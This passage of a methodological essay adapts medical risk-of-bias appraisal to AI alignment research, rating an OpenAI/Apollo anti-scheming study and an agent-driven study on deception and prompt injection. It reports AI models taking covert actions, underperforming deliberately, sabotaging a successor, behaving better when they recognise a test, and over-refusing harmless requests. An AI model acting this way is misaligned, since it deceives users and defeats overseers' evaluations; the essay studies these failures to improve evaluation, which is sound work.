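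The five tests will seldom be independent if they all use the same pair of models. One lucky training run could make the trained model look better on all five, and a team might then present these results as five separate confirmations. The team would need to train more models, because correcting for the number of benchmarks would not solve this problem.

Evidence from other fields suggests that such choices matter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research in the social and behavioural sciences in which only about half of published claims replicated with new data, and only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original results. Selective reporting is one possible cause, and coding errors are another. The same paper cites a finding that about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code contain substantial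 coding errors. These figures can't show how often alignment results would fail, but alignment teams have at least as many choices to make, including prompt wording and model settings.

Teams do not need to commit to every choice in advance if they show readers the options they chose from. The probe in Heidari and colleagues' study did well at each model's best layer but worse than chance at some others. They published its performance at every layer, so readers can see how much the headline figure depends on picking the best one.

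### Leakage

- 6.1: Did the team keep the test tasks, and near copies of them, out of the training data?
- 6.2: Did it finish developing the method before anyone saw results on the test?
- 6.3: Does the effect also appear on tasks that someone else wrote independently?

Moons and colleagues define data leakage as the accidental use of development data in evaluation, which typically makes a model look better than it is. They recommend evaluating a model on data that was not used to train it, choose between versions or tune its settings. PROBAST+AI has one question about leakage, in its analysis domain, which covers whether a team that split its data avoided it.

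A risk-of-bias tool needs to ask more than one question about alignment methods, because the training and test tasks often come from the same description of the unwanted behaviour. Suppose 300 of the chat-model team's 500 test tasks are near copies of training tasks, and the other 200 are new. The comparison model makes false reports on 30% of the tasks in each set.

| | Near copies (300) | New tasks (200) | All tasks (500) |
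|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 90 (30%) | 60 (30%) | 150 (30%) |
| Trained model | 6 (2%) | 44 (22%) | 50 (10%) |

The overall fall is 20 points, as the team reported, but only 8 points on new tasks. If the team published results for training tasks and new tasks separately, a reader could see that the model had mostly learned about the training tasks.

The starting model's pretraining data may also have included the test, a risk that Yu and colleagues also raise. If both models come from the same starting model, they share this exposure, so it does not necessarily favour either. It could still distort the result if the method helps the model recall the test. Larger models are typically more prone to this contamination, according to research that Li and colleagues cite, probably because they memorise more.

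Question 6.2 covers a slower form of leakage, in which the tasks never enter the training data but the developers use the test results to adjust the method. The team tests the model, finds that it still makes false reports about database tasks, adds database examples to the training, and tests it again. After twenty rounds, the method may work much better on those 500 tasks than on the behaviour in general.

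Leakage overlaps with selection of results, so an appraiser needs a rule to avoid counting one fault twice. A fault counts as leakage if the team used test results to change the method or train new models, and as selection if the team chose which of its existing results to publish.

### From answers to a judgement

An appraiser could combine the answers under RoB 2's worst-domain rule. PROBAST+AI leaves more to the appraiser's judgment, because a single "no" does not automatically put a domain at high risk. It also lets the appraiser rate a domain "unclear" if the paper lacks the necessary information.

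The "unclear" rating would be useful for alignment papers, which may leave out much of what the six domains require. Poor reporting influenced the choice of tool in *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a systematic review of programs that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The reviewers mainly used the older version of PROBAST, partly because many studies did not report their safeguards against leakage or how they tuned their models. They reasoned that a full assessment with the new version would mostly have shown that the studies were poorly reported, not that they were biased.

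The same could happen with the draft. If nearly every alignment result were rated high risk because nobody had reported the number of training runs, the ratings would not help a reader choose between results. Recording "unclear" separately from "high" would at least show which papers have a known fault and which only left out information. Authors could also easily improve an "unclear" rating by answering the question.

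However, an "unclear" rating should not reassure anyone, because a team that trained twenty models and published the best one has more reason to omit how many it trained than a team that trained two.

### Applicability to stronger models and determined attackers

A result can be free of bias and still be of little use to a particular reader, so Moons and colleagues rate applicability separately from bias in three of their four domains. For example, a prediction model could be well built for hospital patients but poorly suited to a family doctor's patients with milder symptoms.

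For alignment methods, the separate judgement would cover whether the effect is likely to hold in a stronger model, under attack, and in ordinary use. If the team ran the chat-model experiment perfectly on a small model, the 20-point fall is a sound result about that model. A company that uses the same model could rate the result's applicability as high, while a regulator worried about models ten times larger could rate it as low, and both would be right. Marking the result down for bias because it might not hold in larger models would mislead the company.

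There is reason to doubt that results transfer to stronger models. Heidari and colleagues cite research suggesting that evaluation awareness grows with model size, so a large model may recognize a test that a small one does not. In their own data, expressed awareness shows no simple trend with size. The larger Olmo3 model showed signs of awareness in 6.1% of its answers and the smaller one in 3.2%, but the largest model in the study, from a different family, did so in only 0.17%. Since size alone can't settle whether a result will transfer, a reader would do better to check whether the method was tested on at least two sizes from the same family.

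The chat-model test also doesn't measure resistance to attack, because nobody tries to make the model lie. A user who insists that the program must be finished by noon, or an attacker who tries thousands of prompts, might bring the false reports back. Most safety benchmarks wouldn't reveal this, because they test only for known risks. Yu and colleagues classed only 33 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed as searches for new variants of risks that researchers already understood.

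Finally, the practical value of a result depends on how often the tested situation arises. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose in deployment. If one in 100 of a company's programming requests is impossible, a model that falsely reports success on 10% of such tasks will do so about 10 times in 10,000 requests. At a company where one request in ten is impossible, it will do so about 100 times. The benchmark score is 10% in both cases, so estimating the risk also requires knowing how many of the company's requests are impossible.

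## How would two recent alignment results be judged?

An appraiser can apply the six draft domains to two published results. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that a form of training greatly reduced scheming. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme reported that AI agents could devise training that corrects misbehaviour in other models.

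One appraiser made all the judgements below, and another might well disagree, as experienced raters using RoB 2 often did. Any domain not rated low risk has either a known fault or missing information. The judgements on the 2025 result are based on the two organisations' announcements, so the full paper may resolve some of the doubts.

### The two claims

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describe the same experiment. The researchers used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming. A covert action is the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. Their method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception.

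The researchers trained models on a narrow set of environments involving one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that also covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and other failures. The covert action rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. The o3 figure is the result appraised here.

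The other result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). They used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received its scores, and tried again.

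For deception, the agents worked on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and made more than 150 attempts. The test was MASK, a benchmark of whether a model under pressure will state something it privately holds to be false. The best method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score of 1:

share of gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

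A model that improves from 0.50 to 0.91 has closed 82% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of this share over three sets of MASK questions. Shares of 90%, 90% and 68% would give an overall score of 82%, but if the third share were zero, the overall score would also be zero. An agent therefore could not do well by improving results on only one set.

| Part of the claim | Anti-scheming training | Automated researchers |
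|---|---|---|
| Starting model | o3 | Gemma-2-2B |
| Method | Training to reason about principles against covert action | Agent-designed training to state the same belief with or without pressure |
| Comparison model | o3 before this training | Gemma-2-2B before this training |
| Test | 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments | Three sets of MASK questions |
| Judge | Not described in the announcements | MASK's own scorer, or a close substitute |
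| Outcome | Covert action rate fell from 13% to 0.4% | 82% of the gap closed |

### Comparison

Both results compare a model with itself before training. For Gemma this is a known fault, because the original model had no extra training of any kind. For o3, neither announcement mentions a copy trained for just as long without the principles.

Both studies contain indirect evidence that extra training alone would not produce the improvement. When the researchers gave the anti-scheming version of o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its covert action rate rose slightly, from 0.3% to 0.8%. In the Gemma study, the agents' worst methods can serve as a rough placebo because they had the same training budget. In a separate audit, Gemma scored 8.1 after training with a method near the bottom of the deception ranking and 7.5 without the training, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is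 worse.

Neither announcement gives the number of training runs behind the o3 result, though o4-mini's improvement by a similar factor is reassuring. Chen and colleagues trained every method proposed by human researchers with three seeds but do not report doing so for the agents' winning method. Anthropic's summary of the study gives an average of 85% over several runs on deception, so the 82% does not seem to come from one lucky search. Both results get "some concerns".

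### Departures from the stated method

The Gemma result is at low risk here. The agent had to write a description of its method before any training and could not change it once the results were in. A monitoring model compared the description with the code and rejected methods where the two differed. A separate evaluator then scored every trained model in the same way. The winning method has several ingredients, including pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, but the claim is about the method as a whole.

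For o3, it is unclear from the announcements whether the model could see the principles during the test. If the trained model had them in its prompt and the comparison model did not, the prompt could account for part of the fall. The judgement is "some concerns" because this information is missing.

### Missing runs and outputs

Under one of the anti-scheming principles, the model should refuse and alert someone if it cannot act within the rules. A model that refuses a task takes no covert action, so refusals could account for some of the fall in covert actions, but the announcements give no refusal rates. Refusals could hardly explain the whole fall, though. In 1,000 tasks, the trained o3 would take about four covert actions. To match the 13% rate from before training, it would have to attempt only 31 tasks and refuse the other 969. A more plausible refusal rate, such as 30%, would barely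 change the result but would matter a great deal to anyone using the model.

Chen and colleagues plot the score of every method the agents submitted, including those they disqualified, so the reader can see the failures. But they do not report how often the trained Gemma avoided MASK's questions. This matters because a model that stops stating its beliefs cannot be caught contradicting them, although according to the agents' briefing, refusing or hedging could not raise the score.

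Another experiment in the study shows why the count matters. Agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to improve on ten safety measures at once. Of the 73 submissions that failed the checks, 69 failed at least partly because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best of these scored 48, compared with 22 for the best submission that passed. Both headline results get "some concerns" for missing information.

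### Measurement of the behaviour

The o3 result has a known fault, evaluation awareness, which the researchers found by checking for it. They searched the models' written reasoning for explicit remarks about being evaluated. The share of samples with such remarks rose after the anti-scheming training, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers then edited o3's reasoning and found that covert actions became more common when they removed the idea that it was being tested and less common when they added it. Both organisations acknowledge that evaluation awareness may explain part of the improvement.

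By a rough calculation, *expressed* awareness of being tested could explain only part of the fall in covert actions. If o3 had suspected no test and had acted covertly in all of the 4.5% of samples where it mentioned one, its covert action rate would have been 4.9% instead of 0.4%, still far below the 13% before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. But the calculation doesn't limit the effect of unexpressed awareness, and Heidari and colleagues' probes suggest that models can represent a prompt as a test without mentioning it.

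OpenAI also tested the training on conversations representative of real use, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception fell by 55%, from 31.4% to 14.2%, whereas o3's covert actions fell by 97%. OpenAI warns that the two tests use different methods. It does not fully understand why deception fell less, though awareness is one possible reason.

The announcements do not describe the judge, but judge error is a smaller worry. If the training had no effect, the judge would have had to miss about 97% of the trained model's covert actions to produce this result. The training very probably reduced covert actions, but the roughly thirtyfold reduction probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. This domain is at high risk of bias.

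The Gemma result is judged "some concerns" because information is missing. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it, which would catch gross scoring errors, but they do not report the judge's error rates separately for the trained and untrained models. They did forbid training on the output of larger models, the route by which Li and colleagues found that judges come to favour related models. In their experiments on larger models, they measured evaluation awareness and rejected methods that increased it, but they report no such measurement for Gemma.

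### Selection of the reported result

Chen and colleagues report results for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic, so a reader can see that the 82% for deception is towards the upper end. This domain is at low risk of bias. The researchers chose a model with plenty of room to improve for each kind, but that mainly affects which other models the result applies to.

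OpenAI and Apollo Research published several unflattering findings, including the weaker result on realistic conversations and rare but serious failures that remained after training. This is evidence against heavy selection of results. In the announcements, the researchers do not say whether they chose the 26 evaluations and the averaging method before seeing any results, or how many versions of the training they tried. The judgement is "some concerns" because this information is missing.

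### Leakage

The o3 experiment has a strong safeguard against leakage. OpenAI reports that different researchers built the test environments independently of the training environments, using different methods and for different purposes. Training covered one kind of covert behaviour, and the tests covered many. The effect also appeared in the realistic conversations, though it was smaller.

I judged this domain low risk, but only narrowly. Apollo Research built training environments and also led the evaluations, and the two teams shared the training and test data. Someone could therefore have adjusted the training after seeing test results. An appraiser who gave this more weight would choose "some concerns".

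The Gemma result is at high risk of bias because the agents used the test scores to improve their methods. They never saw the test questions, but they knew which benchmarks they were working on and received a score after each attempt. Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. The exaggeration would probably be smaller here because the methods differed.

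Another of their experiments shows how misleading leakage can be. A team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and received scores from only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not worked on, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second. This is why the main experiments use three to five sets of questions for each kind of misbehaviour.

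The researchers kept back another benchmark that the agents never knew about. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. For a final test, they used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios, converses with the tested model, and tries to provoke the unwanted behaviour. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Nobody had used Petri scores to choose the method.

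In three-turn conversations, the winning method lowered Gemma's average Petri score for deception from 7.5 to 5.65. If 1 is a perfect score, that closes about 28% of the gap, compared with 82% on MASK. The scales differ, so leakage doesn't explain all of the shortfall. But a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.42, which is slightly better than the winner, though the difference is within the margin of error. The winner's higher rank therefore brought no visible benefit outside the benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small model may have reached a limit, or that the improvement continues too slowly for this comparison to detect.

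Transfer was much better for prompt injection. The Petri score there fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closes about 86% of the gap.

### The judgements together

An appraiser should judge each result separately. In the table, the Petri result for deception has a better rating than the 82% result, even though both come from the same paper and the same method.

| Domain | o3: covert actions | Gemma: 82% on MASK | Gemma: Petri score |
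|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Some concerns (cannot tell) | Some concerns (known fault) | Some concerns (known fault) |
| Departures | Some concerns (cannot tell) | Low | Low |
| Missing runs and outputs | Some concerns (cannot tell) | Some concerns (cannot tell) | Some concerns (cannot tell) |
| Measurement | High (known fault) | Some concerns (cannot tell) | Some concerns (cannot tell) |
| Selection | Some concerns (cannot tell) | Low | Low |
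| Leakage | Low | High (known fault) | Low |
| Overall | High | High | Some concerns |

The Petri result still has a measurement weakness because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, conducted and scored the conversations. The paper does not report how well Claude's scores for Gemma agree with human scores.

Both headline results are at high risk of bias because of the size of the effects they report. An appraiser who was asked only whether each method had *some* effect could reasonably be more lenient, since the o3 result still holds after the rough calculation about expressed awareness, and the Gemma result also appears on tests the agents never saw.

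### The missing sentences

Most of the entries marked "cannot tell" need only a sentence or two from the authors. The blanks stand for figures.

| Domain | For the o3 result | For the Gemma result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "We trained __ models of each kind. The comparison models had equally long training without the principles, and the rates ranged from __ to __." | "We retrained the winning method with __ new seeds. A copy trained for as long on its own ordinary answers closed __% of the gap." |
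| Departures | "Neither model had the principles in its prompt during the test." | None needed |
| Missing runs and outputs | "We left out __ training runs. The models refused __% and __% of tasks." | "The models gave evasive answers to __% and __% of the questions." |
| Measurement | "The judge was __. It caught __% of one model's covert actions and __% of the other's." | "The judge caught __% of one model's false statements and __% of the other's. Remarks about being tested appeared in __% and __% of answers." |
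| Selection | "We fixed the 26 evaluations and the averaging rule before we tested any trained model." | None needed |
| Leakage | "Nobody changed the training after seeing results from these evaluations." | None needed |

Better reporting would not fix the two known faults that led to the "high" ratings. To address evaluation awareness, the researchers would need a test that o3 cannot distinguish from ordinary work. To address leakage, Chen and colleagues would need to score the winning method on new MASK questions, though their tests on a held-out benchmark and Petri already reduce much of that concern.

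### The contest with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose training methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. In all seven, the agents' best method did better than the best human idea.

If judged as a contest between agents and humans, this result would be at high risk of bias in the comparison domain, because the agents had about 150 attempts with feedback and the humans had one attempt without it. Chen and colleagues state this limitation and do not treat the figures as a direct comparison. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Only four of the seven cases had a human idea that both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, and in those cases the agents took 8.6 hours.

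Anthropic repeats the warning, but its chart for deception could mislead a hurried reader. It compares 85% for the agents, which is the average of the *best* methods from several runs, with 20% for six human researchers, which is the average of their proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one. Depending on what "20% better" means, the best human proposal scored roughly 62% to 71%, much closer to the agents.

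The costs are also hard to compare. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, while eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200. But *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the $4 covers only the use of the language model, not the processors for training.

Another experiment in the paper tested whether human ideas help the agents. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, keeping everything else the same. The two groups performed similarly. This comparison is better controlled than the contest because it has repeated runs and equal effort, which the contest lacks.

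### What happened to the models' other abilities

In its summary, Anthropic describes the agents' fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, a German magazine article, repeats the claim even though it warns readers not to mistake ten benchmarks for alignment as a whole. But according to the paper's appendix, scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell for all ten winning methods. They fell by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the methods, including the one for deception.

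All ten methods passed because the check disqualified a method only if its 95% interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 test prompts, a method's score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for it to be disqualified. Chen and colleagues explain that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged.

Chance is unlikely to explain why all ten results fell. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,024. The results are not independent, because some share an untrained model. But there are five untrained models, and even if all the results for each one always moved together, the chance would be only 1 in 32.

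*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in the version published on 28 August 2026, stated in its main results section that the winning methods preserve general capability. The later version moderates the wording by dropping "Reliably" from the title, adding "Well-characterized", and stating that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

### Would the results hold in stronger models?

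Both research groups are cautious about applying their results to stronger models. Apollo Research concludes that the anti-scheming training, as studied, is not sufficient for future models. During a capability training run at OpenAI with no anti-scheming component, the share of samples containing explicit remarks about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. If that continues, tests of this kind will become harder to interpret.

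The researchers also tested the method on a version of o4-mini that they had first trained to have the goal of sabotaging its successor. The anti-scheming training largely suppressed that goal, but further adversarial testing found exceptions. The researchers did not try to make the model resist the training itself, which a more capable scheming model might do.

Chen and colleagues tested each winning method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the benefit remained. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was working to improve the Petri score in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement survives extensive further training,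 a check that OpenAI and Apollo Research ran on a smaller scale with o4-mini.

An earlier Anthropic study gives a reason for caution. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine Claude agents working with small open models almost perfectly solved a problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. When Anthropic applied the winning method to its production model Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point and not statistically significant.

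### Critiques and replications

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant published critique, though it appeared before the Gemma study. It argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no model is trying to sabotage the work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adds that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make mistakes that are more correlated than those of human researchers.

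Chen and colleagues respond that their problem is safer to automate. In the first version, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to "pre-specified" benchmarks or evaluations, which is more accurate because fallible people and models design and score benchmarks. The worry about correlated mistakes also applies to their study, because Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, conducted and judged the Petri conversations, and looked for cheating.

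No independent replication of either result seems to have appeared. Chen and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks, and retraining Gemma with the winning method takes about half an hour on one processor, so an outside team could easily check that result. The o3 result is much harder to check because outsiders cannot retrain o3 without OpenAI's help, and even Apollo Research needed special access to read the model's reasoning.

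## How could such a standard be tested and adopted?

The draft domains rest on the assumption that teams that skip a safeguard tend to report effects that are too large. Medical researchers have tested the same assumption about their own safeguards through meta-epidemiology, which checks whether flawed trials report larger benefits than sound ones.

### Do flawed trials report larger effects?

Researchers compare flawed trials with sound ones within each meta-analysis, which pools trials of similar treatments for the same condition, and then average the differences across all the meta-analyses. Comparing every flawed trial with every sound one would mislead, because the treatments differ too. Surgeons, for example, can seldom blind their patients, and surgery may work better than tablets.

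The usual measure is a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the comparison group, and for a bad outcome a figure below 1 means the treated group did better. If a drug's odds ratio is 0.60 in unblinded trials and 0.75 in blinded ones, the ratio of odds ratios is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80, and researchers say that the unblinded trials exaggerated the effect by 20%.

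Exaggerating an odds ratio by these percentages can inflate the apparent benefit by a larger percentage. Suppose 20% of untreated patients have a stroke and a drug has a true odds ratio of 0.80, which lowers the risk to 16.7%. A 13% exaggeration lowers the odds ratio to 0.70 and the apparent risk to 14.8%. The apparent benefit grows by more than half, from 3.3 percentage points to 5.2.

Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical evidence of bias*, studied 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses in pregnancy and childbirth. Trials with inadequate allocation concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 41%, trials whose reports left concealment unclear by 30%, and trials that were not double-blind by 17% (ratios of 0.59, 0.70 and 0.83). The Cochrane handbook's summary combines the first two groups, but the separate figures are more useful to an appraiser. They suggest that a paper with no description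 of concealment deserves a good deal of suspicion, though less than one that describes a bad method.

Later researchers found smaller exaggerations in a larger sample. Savović and colleagues (2012) combined seven earlier studies into a set of 1,973 trials from 234 meta-analyses for the BRANDO study, *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*. The ratio was 0.89 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.96) for trials with an inadequate or unclear random sequence, 0.93 (0.87 to 0.99) for those with inadequate or unclear concealment, and 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96) for those without clear double-blinding. Most of the exaggeration was in subjective outcomes, with little sign of it in deaths or other objective outcomes.

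That pattern makes sense for blinding, since a hopeful assessor cannot change whether a patient has died. But it is odd for concealment, because a doctor who steers the sickest patients into the comparison group should distort the death rate as much as the pain scores. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) mention this puzzle in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* as a reason to suspect that meta-epidemiological studies can be biased too.

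### The study that found no effect of blinding

MetaBLIND, a study by Moustgaard and colleagues, weakened confidence in blinding more than any other. Earlier researchers had mostly compared trials described as double-blind with all the others, although the term has no fixed meaning. Moustgaard and colleagues instead recorded separately whether patients, care providers and outcome assessors were blinded, and emailed some of the trials' authors when this was unclear. They also sorted outcomes by who reported them. Their final sample had 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses.

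| Who was not blinded | Type of outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 18 (132) | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Reported by blinded assessors | 14 (95) | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Care providers | Decided by care providers, such as readmission | 29 (173) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Care providers | Reported by blinded patients or assessors | 13 (91) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
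| Outcome assessors | Subjective, reported by assessors | 46 (397) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

None of the five comparisons shows a clear exaggeration. The old comparison of double-blind trials with the rest gave a ratio of 1.02 (0.90 to 1.13). When the researchers grouped the assessors' outcomes by how much judgement they required, the ratios were 0.94 for low subjectivity, 1.05 for moderate and 1.10 for high. Any trend was therefore the opposite of the one expected, though the intervals overlap widely.

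Moustgaard and colleagues had not expected this, and offer three explanations: blinding may matter less than people believe, the method may be unreliable, or the estimates may be too imprecise. Imprecision could easily account for the result on patient-reported outcomes, where only 33 of the 132 trials had blinded patients and the interval extends to an exaggeration of 39%. It explains the result on assessors less well, because that interval makes an average exaggeration of much more than 14% unlikely, although BRANDO's 13% falls just within it.

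Confounding is harder to assess. Trials with blinded assessors were also more likely to have adequate concealment, which should make blinding look more important than it is. But trials designed to resemble everyday care may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would hide an effect of blinding.

Misclassification could hide one too. The researchers assumed that patients, providers and assessors were all blinded in any placebo-controlled drug trial described as double-blind, unless the report indicated otherwise. They planned to repeat the analysis using only trials with definite information, but had too few. Blinding can also fail during a trial. According to *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs*, only four placebo-controlled antipsychotic trials had tested their blinding, and side effects had revealed the treatment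 in all four.

Porzsolt and Becker (2020), in *Re: Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects*, objected to MetaBLIND's choice of meta-analyses. MetaBLIND used only meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials. They argued that reviewers who think blinding matters would not pool the two, so in their view the study sampled reviewers who thought blinding unimportant. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, but a researcher can't compare the two kinds of trial within a meta-analysis that has only one. Porzsolt and Becker also complained that the study ignored other differences between the trials. This is unfair, because MetaBLIND adjusted separately for concealment, missing data and trial size.

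Comparisons within a single trial avoid most of this problem. In some trials, a blinded and an unblinded assessor score the same patients. Moustgaard and colleagues cite reviews of 51 such trials, in which unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average. They also cite 12 trials that randomised patients to blinded or unblinded parts of the same study. Where these trials tested complementary medicine and used patient-reported outcomes, lack of blinding inflated the effect by 0.56 standard deviations. But such trials are rare, and investigators may be most likely to arrange a second assessment when they already fear bias.

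Reviewers who have since pooled this literature disagree about how strong it is. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) combined 41 meta-epidemiological studies in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They give a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, which they rate as high-certainty evidence, and 0.92 for poor concealment. Their most striking figure is 0.36, for outcomes reported by unblinded patients. A difference of 0.56 standard deviations converts to an odds ratio of about 0.36, so this figure probably comes from the small set of complementary-medicine trials and may not apply to much else.

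Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies and were more cautious. For unblinded assessors and yes-or-no outcomes, they found a ratio of 0.82 in comparisons between trials (low-certainty evidence) and 0.86 in comparisons within trials (moderate-certainty evidence). They judged nearly all the studies to be at high or probably high risk of bias, mainly because of confounding and selective reporting.

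Blinding the assessor of a subjective outcome therefore probably matters, but nobody knows how much on average. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend it wherever feasible. Alignment researchers have particular reason to follow that advice, because whether an answer is deceptive or harmful is usually a matter of judgement.

They should also apply it to side effects. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covers 82 trials with unblinded participants, from 20 meta-analyses, and gives a ratio of 0.68 for harms, meaning that drugs looked safer in those trials than in blinded ones. A judge who knows which model received the alignment training might similarly overlook needless refusals.

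### The same test for alignment claims

Suppose a team reports that its method cut rule violations from 20% of a model's outputs to 10%. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.11, so the odds ratio is 0.44. An independent team then tests the same two models with its own tasks and judge, and finds violations in 20% of the untreated model's outputs and 15% of the treated model's, for an odds ratio of 0.71. Dividing 0.44 by 0.71 gives 0.63, so the original team exaggerated the effect by 37% on this scale. The improvement also shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.

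One such ratio cannot show that a flaw in the first experiment caused the result to shrink on retesting. Published results tend to shrink even if the team did nothing wrong, because teams are more likely to publish when luck was on their side. A researcher would need ratios for results that appraisers rated at high risk of bias and for results they rated at low risk. If the ratios average 0.63 for the high-risk results and 0.90 for the low-risk ones, dividing the first by the second gives 0.70, so the exaggeration associated with the flaws is 30%.

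A single ratio is also imprecise. If each team scored 500 outputs from each model, the 95% interval around 0.63 would run from about 0.39 to 1.03, without counting variation between training runs. The number of retested results needed to detect a difference between the groups depends on how much the ratios vary. As a guess, suppose their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The table shows how many results would then give an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

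| True ratio between high-risk and low-risk results | Retested results needed in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 19 | 38 |
| 0.80 | 79 | 158 |
| 0.87 (the BRANDO figure for double-blinding) | about 200 | about 400 |

For each result, the researcher would need both teams' counts of violations and outputs for both models, and a shared definition of a violation. Two appraisers should rate the domains before they know how the retest came out. The results to retest should be drawn at random from a list, because people prefer to retest findings they already doubt.

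An outside team can retest a paper's results by testing the original models again or by training new ones. Testing the original models again can expose a lenient judge or tasks that leaked into training. The team has to train new models to expose a lucky training run or an undertrained comparison model, which costs more and is impossible for outsiders if the starting model is private.

Unreliable ratings would make a real difference look smaller. Suppose the true ratio is 0.63, but a fifth of the results in each group belong in the other. The expected ratio then rises to 0.76, and the apparent exaggeration drops from 37% to 24%. Appraisers should therefore show that they can agree before anyone pays for retests.

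The ratings should also come from ordinary appraisers, because they would be the ones using the tool. For example, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) examined how judgements that Cochrane reviewers had already made about 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses related to the trials' results.

There are probably far too few independent re-evaluations of alignment methods for such a study today, and nobody seems to have listed them. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent check, and the repeated scores that Reuel and colleagues collected describe single models rather than the effect of a method.

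A funder could commission the missing retests, starting with small open models. Even 40 retests on a model of Gemma's size would need little computing. Writing new tasks and checking the judges would probably cost more.

Alignment researchers could get a quicker answer by making comparisons within one experiment. A judge could score the same 1,000 answers twice, with and without the models' names. A team could test its models on tasks the developers had used and on new ones, or with and without cues that suggest a test. Doctors rarely make such comparisons because a second assessor has to examine every patient, whereas a team can easily rescore stored transcripts. Chen and colleagues in effect made one such comparison for leakage in their prompt-injection experiment, where the winning method helped far more on the benchmark the agents had worked on than on the others.

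If 50 teams each ran one of these comparisons, researchers could estimate how much each safeguard matters, with much less confounding than in MetaBLIND. These comparisons seem like the better place to start, but they would not cover everything, because a team can't tell from stored transcripts how many failed training runs a paper omits.

### Who could require it

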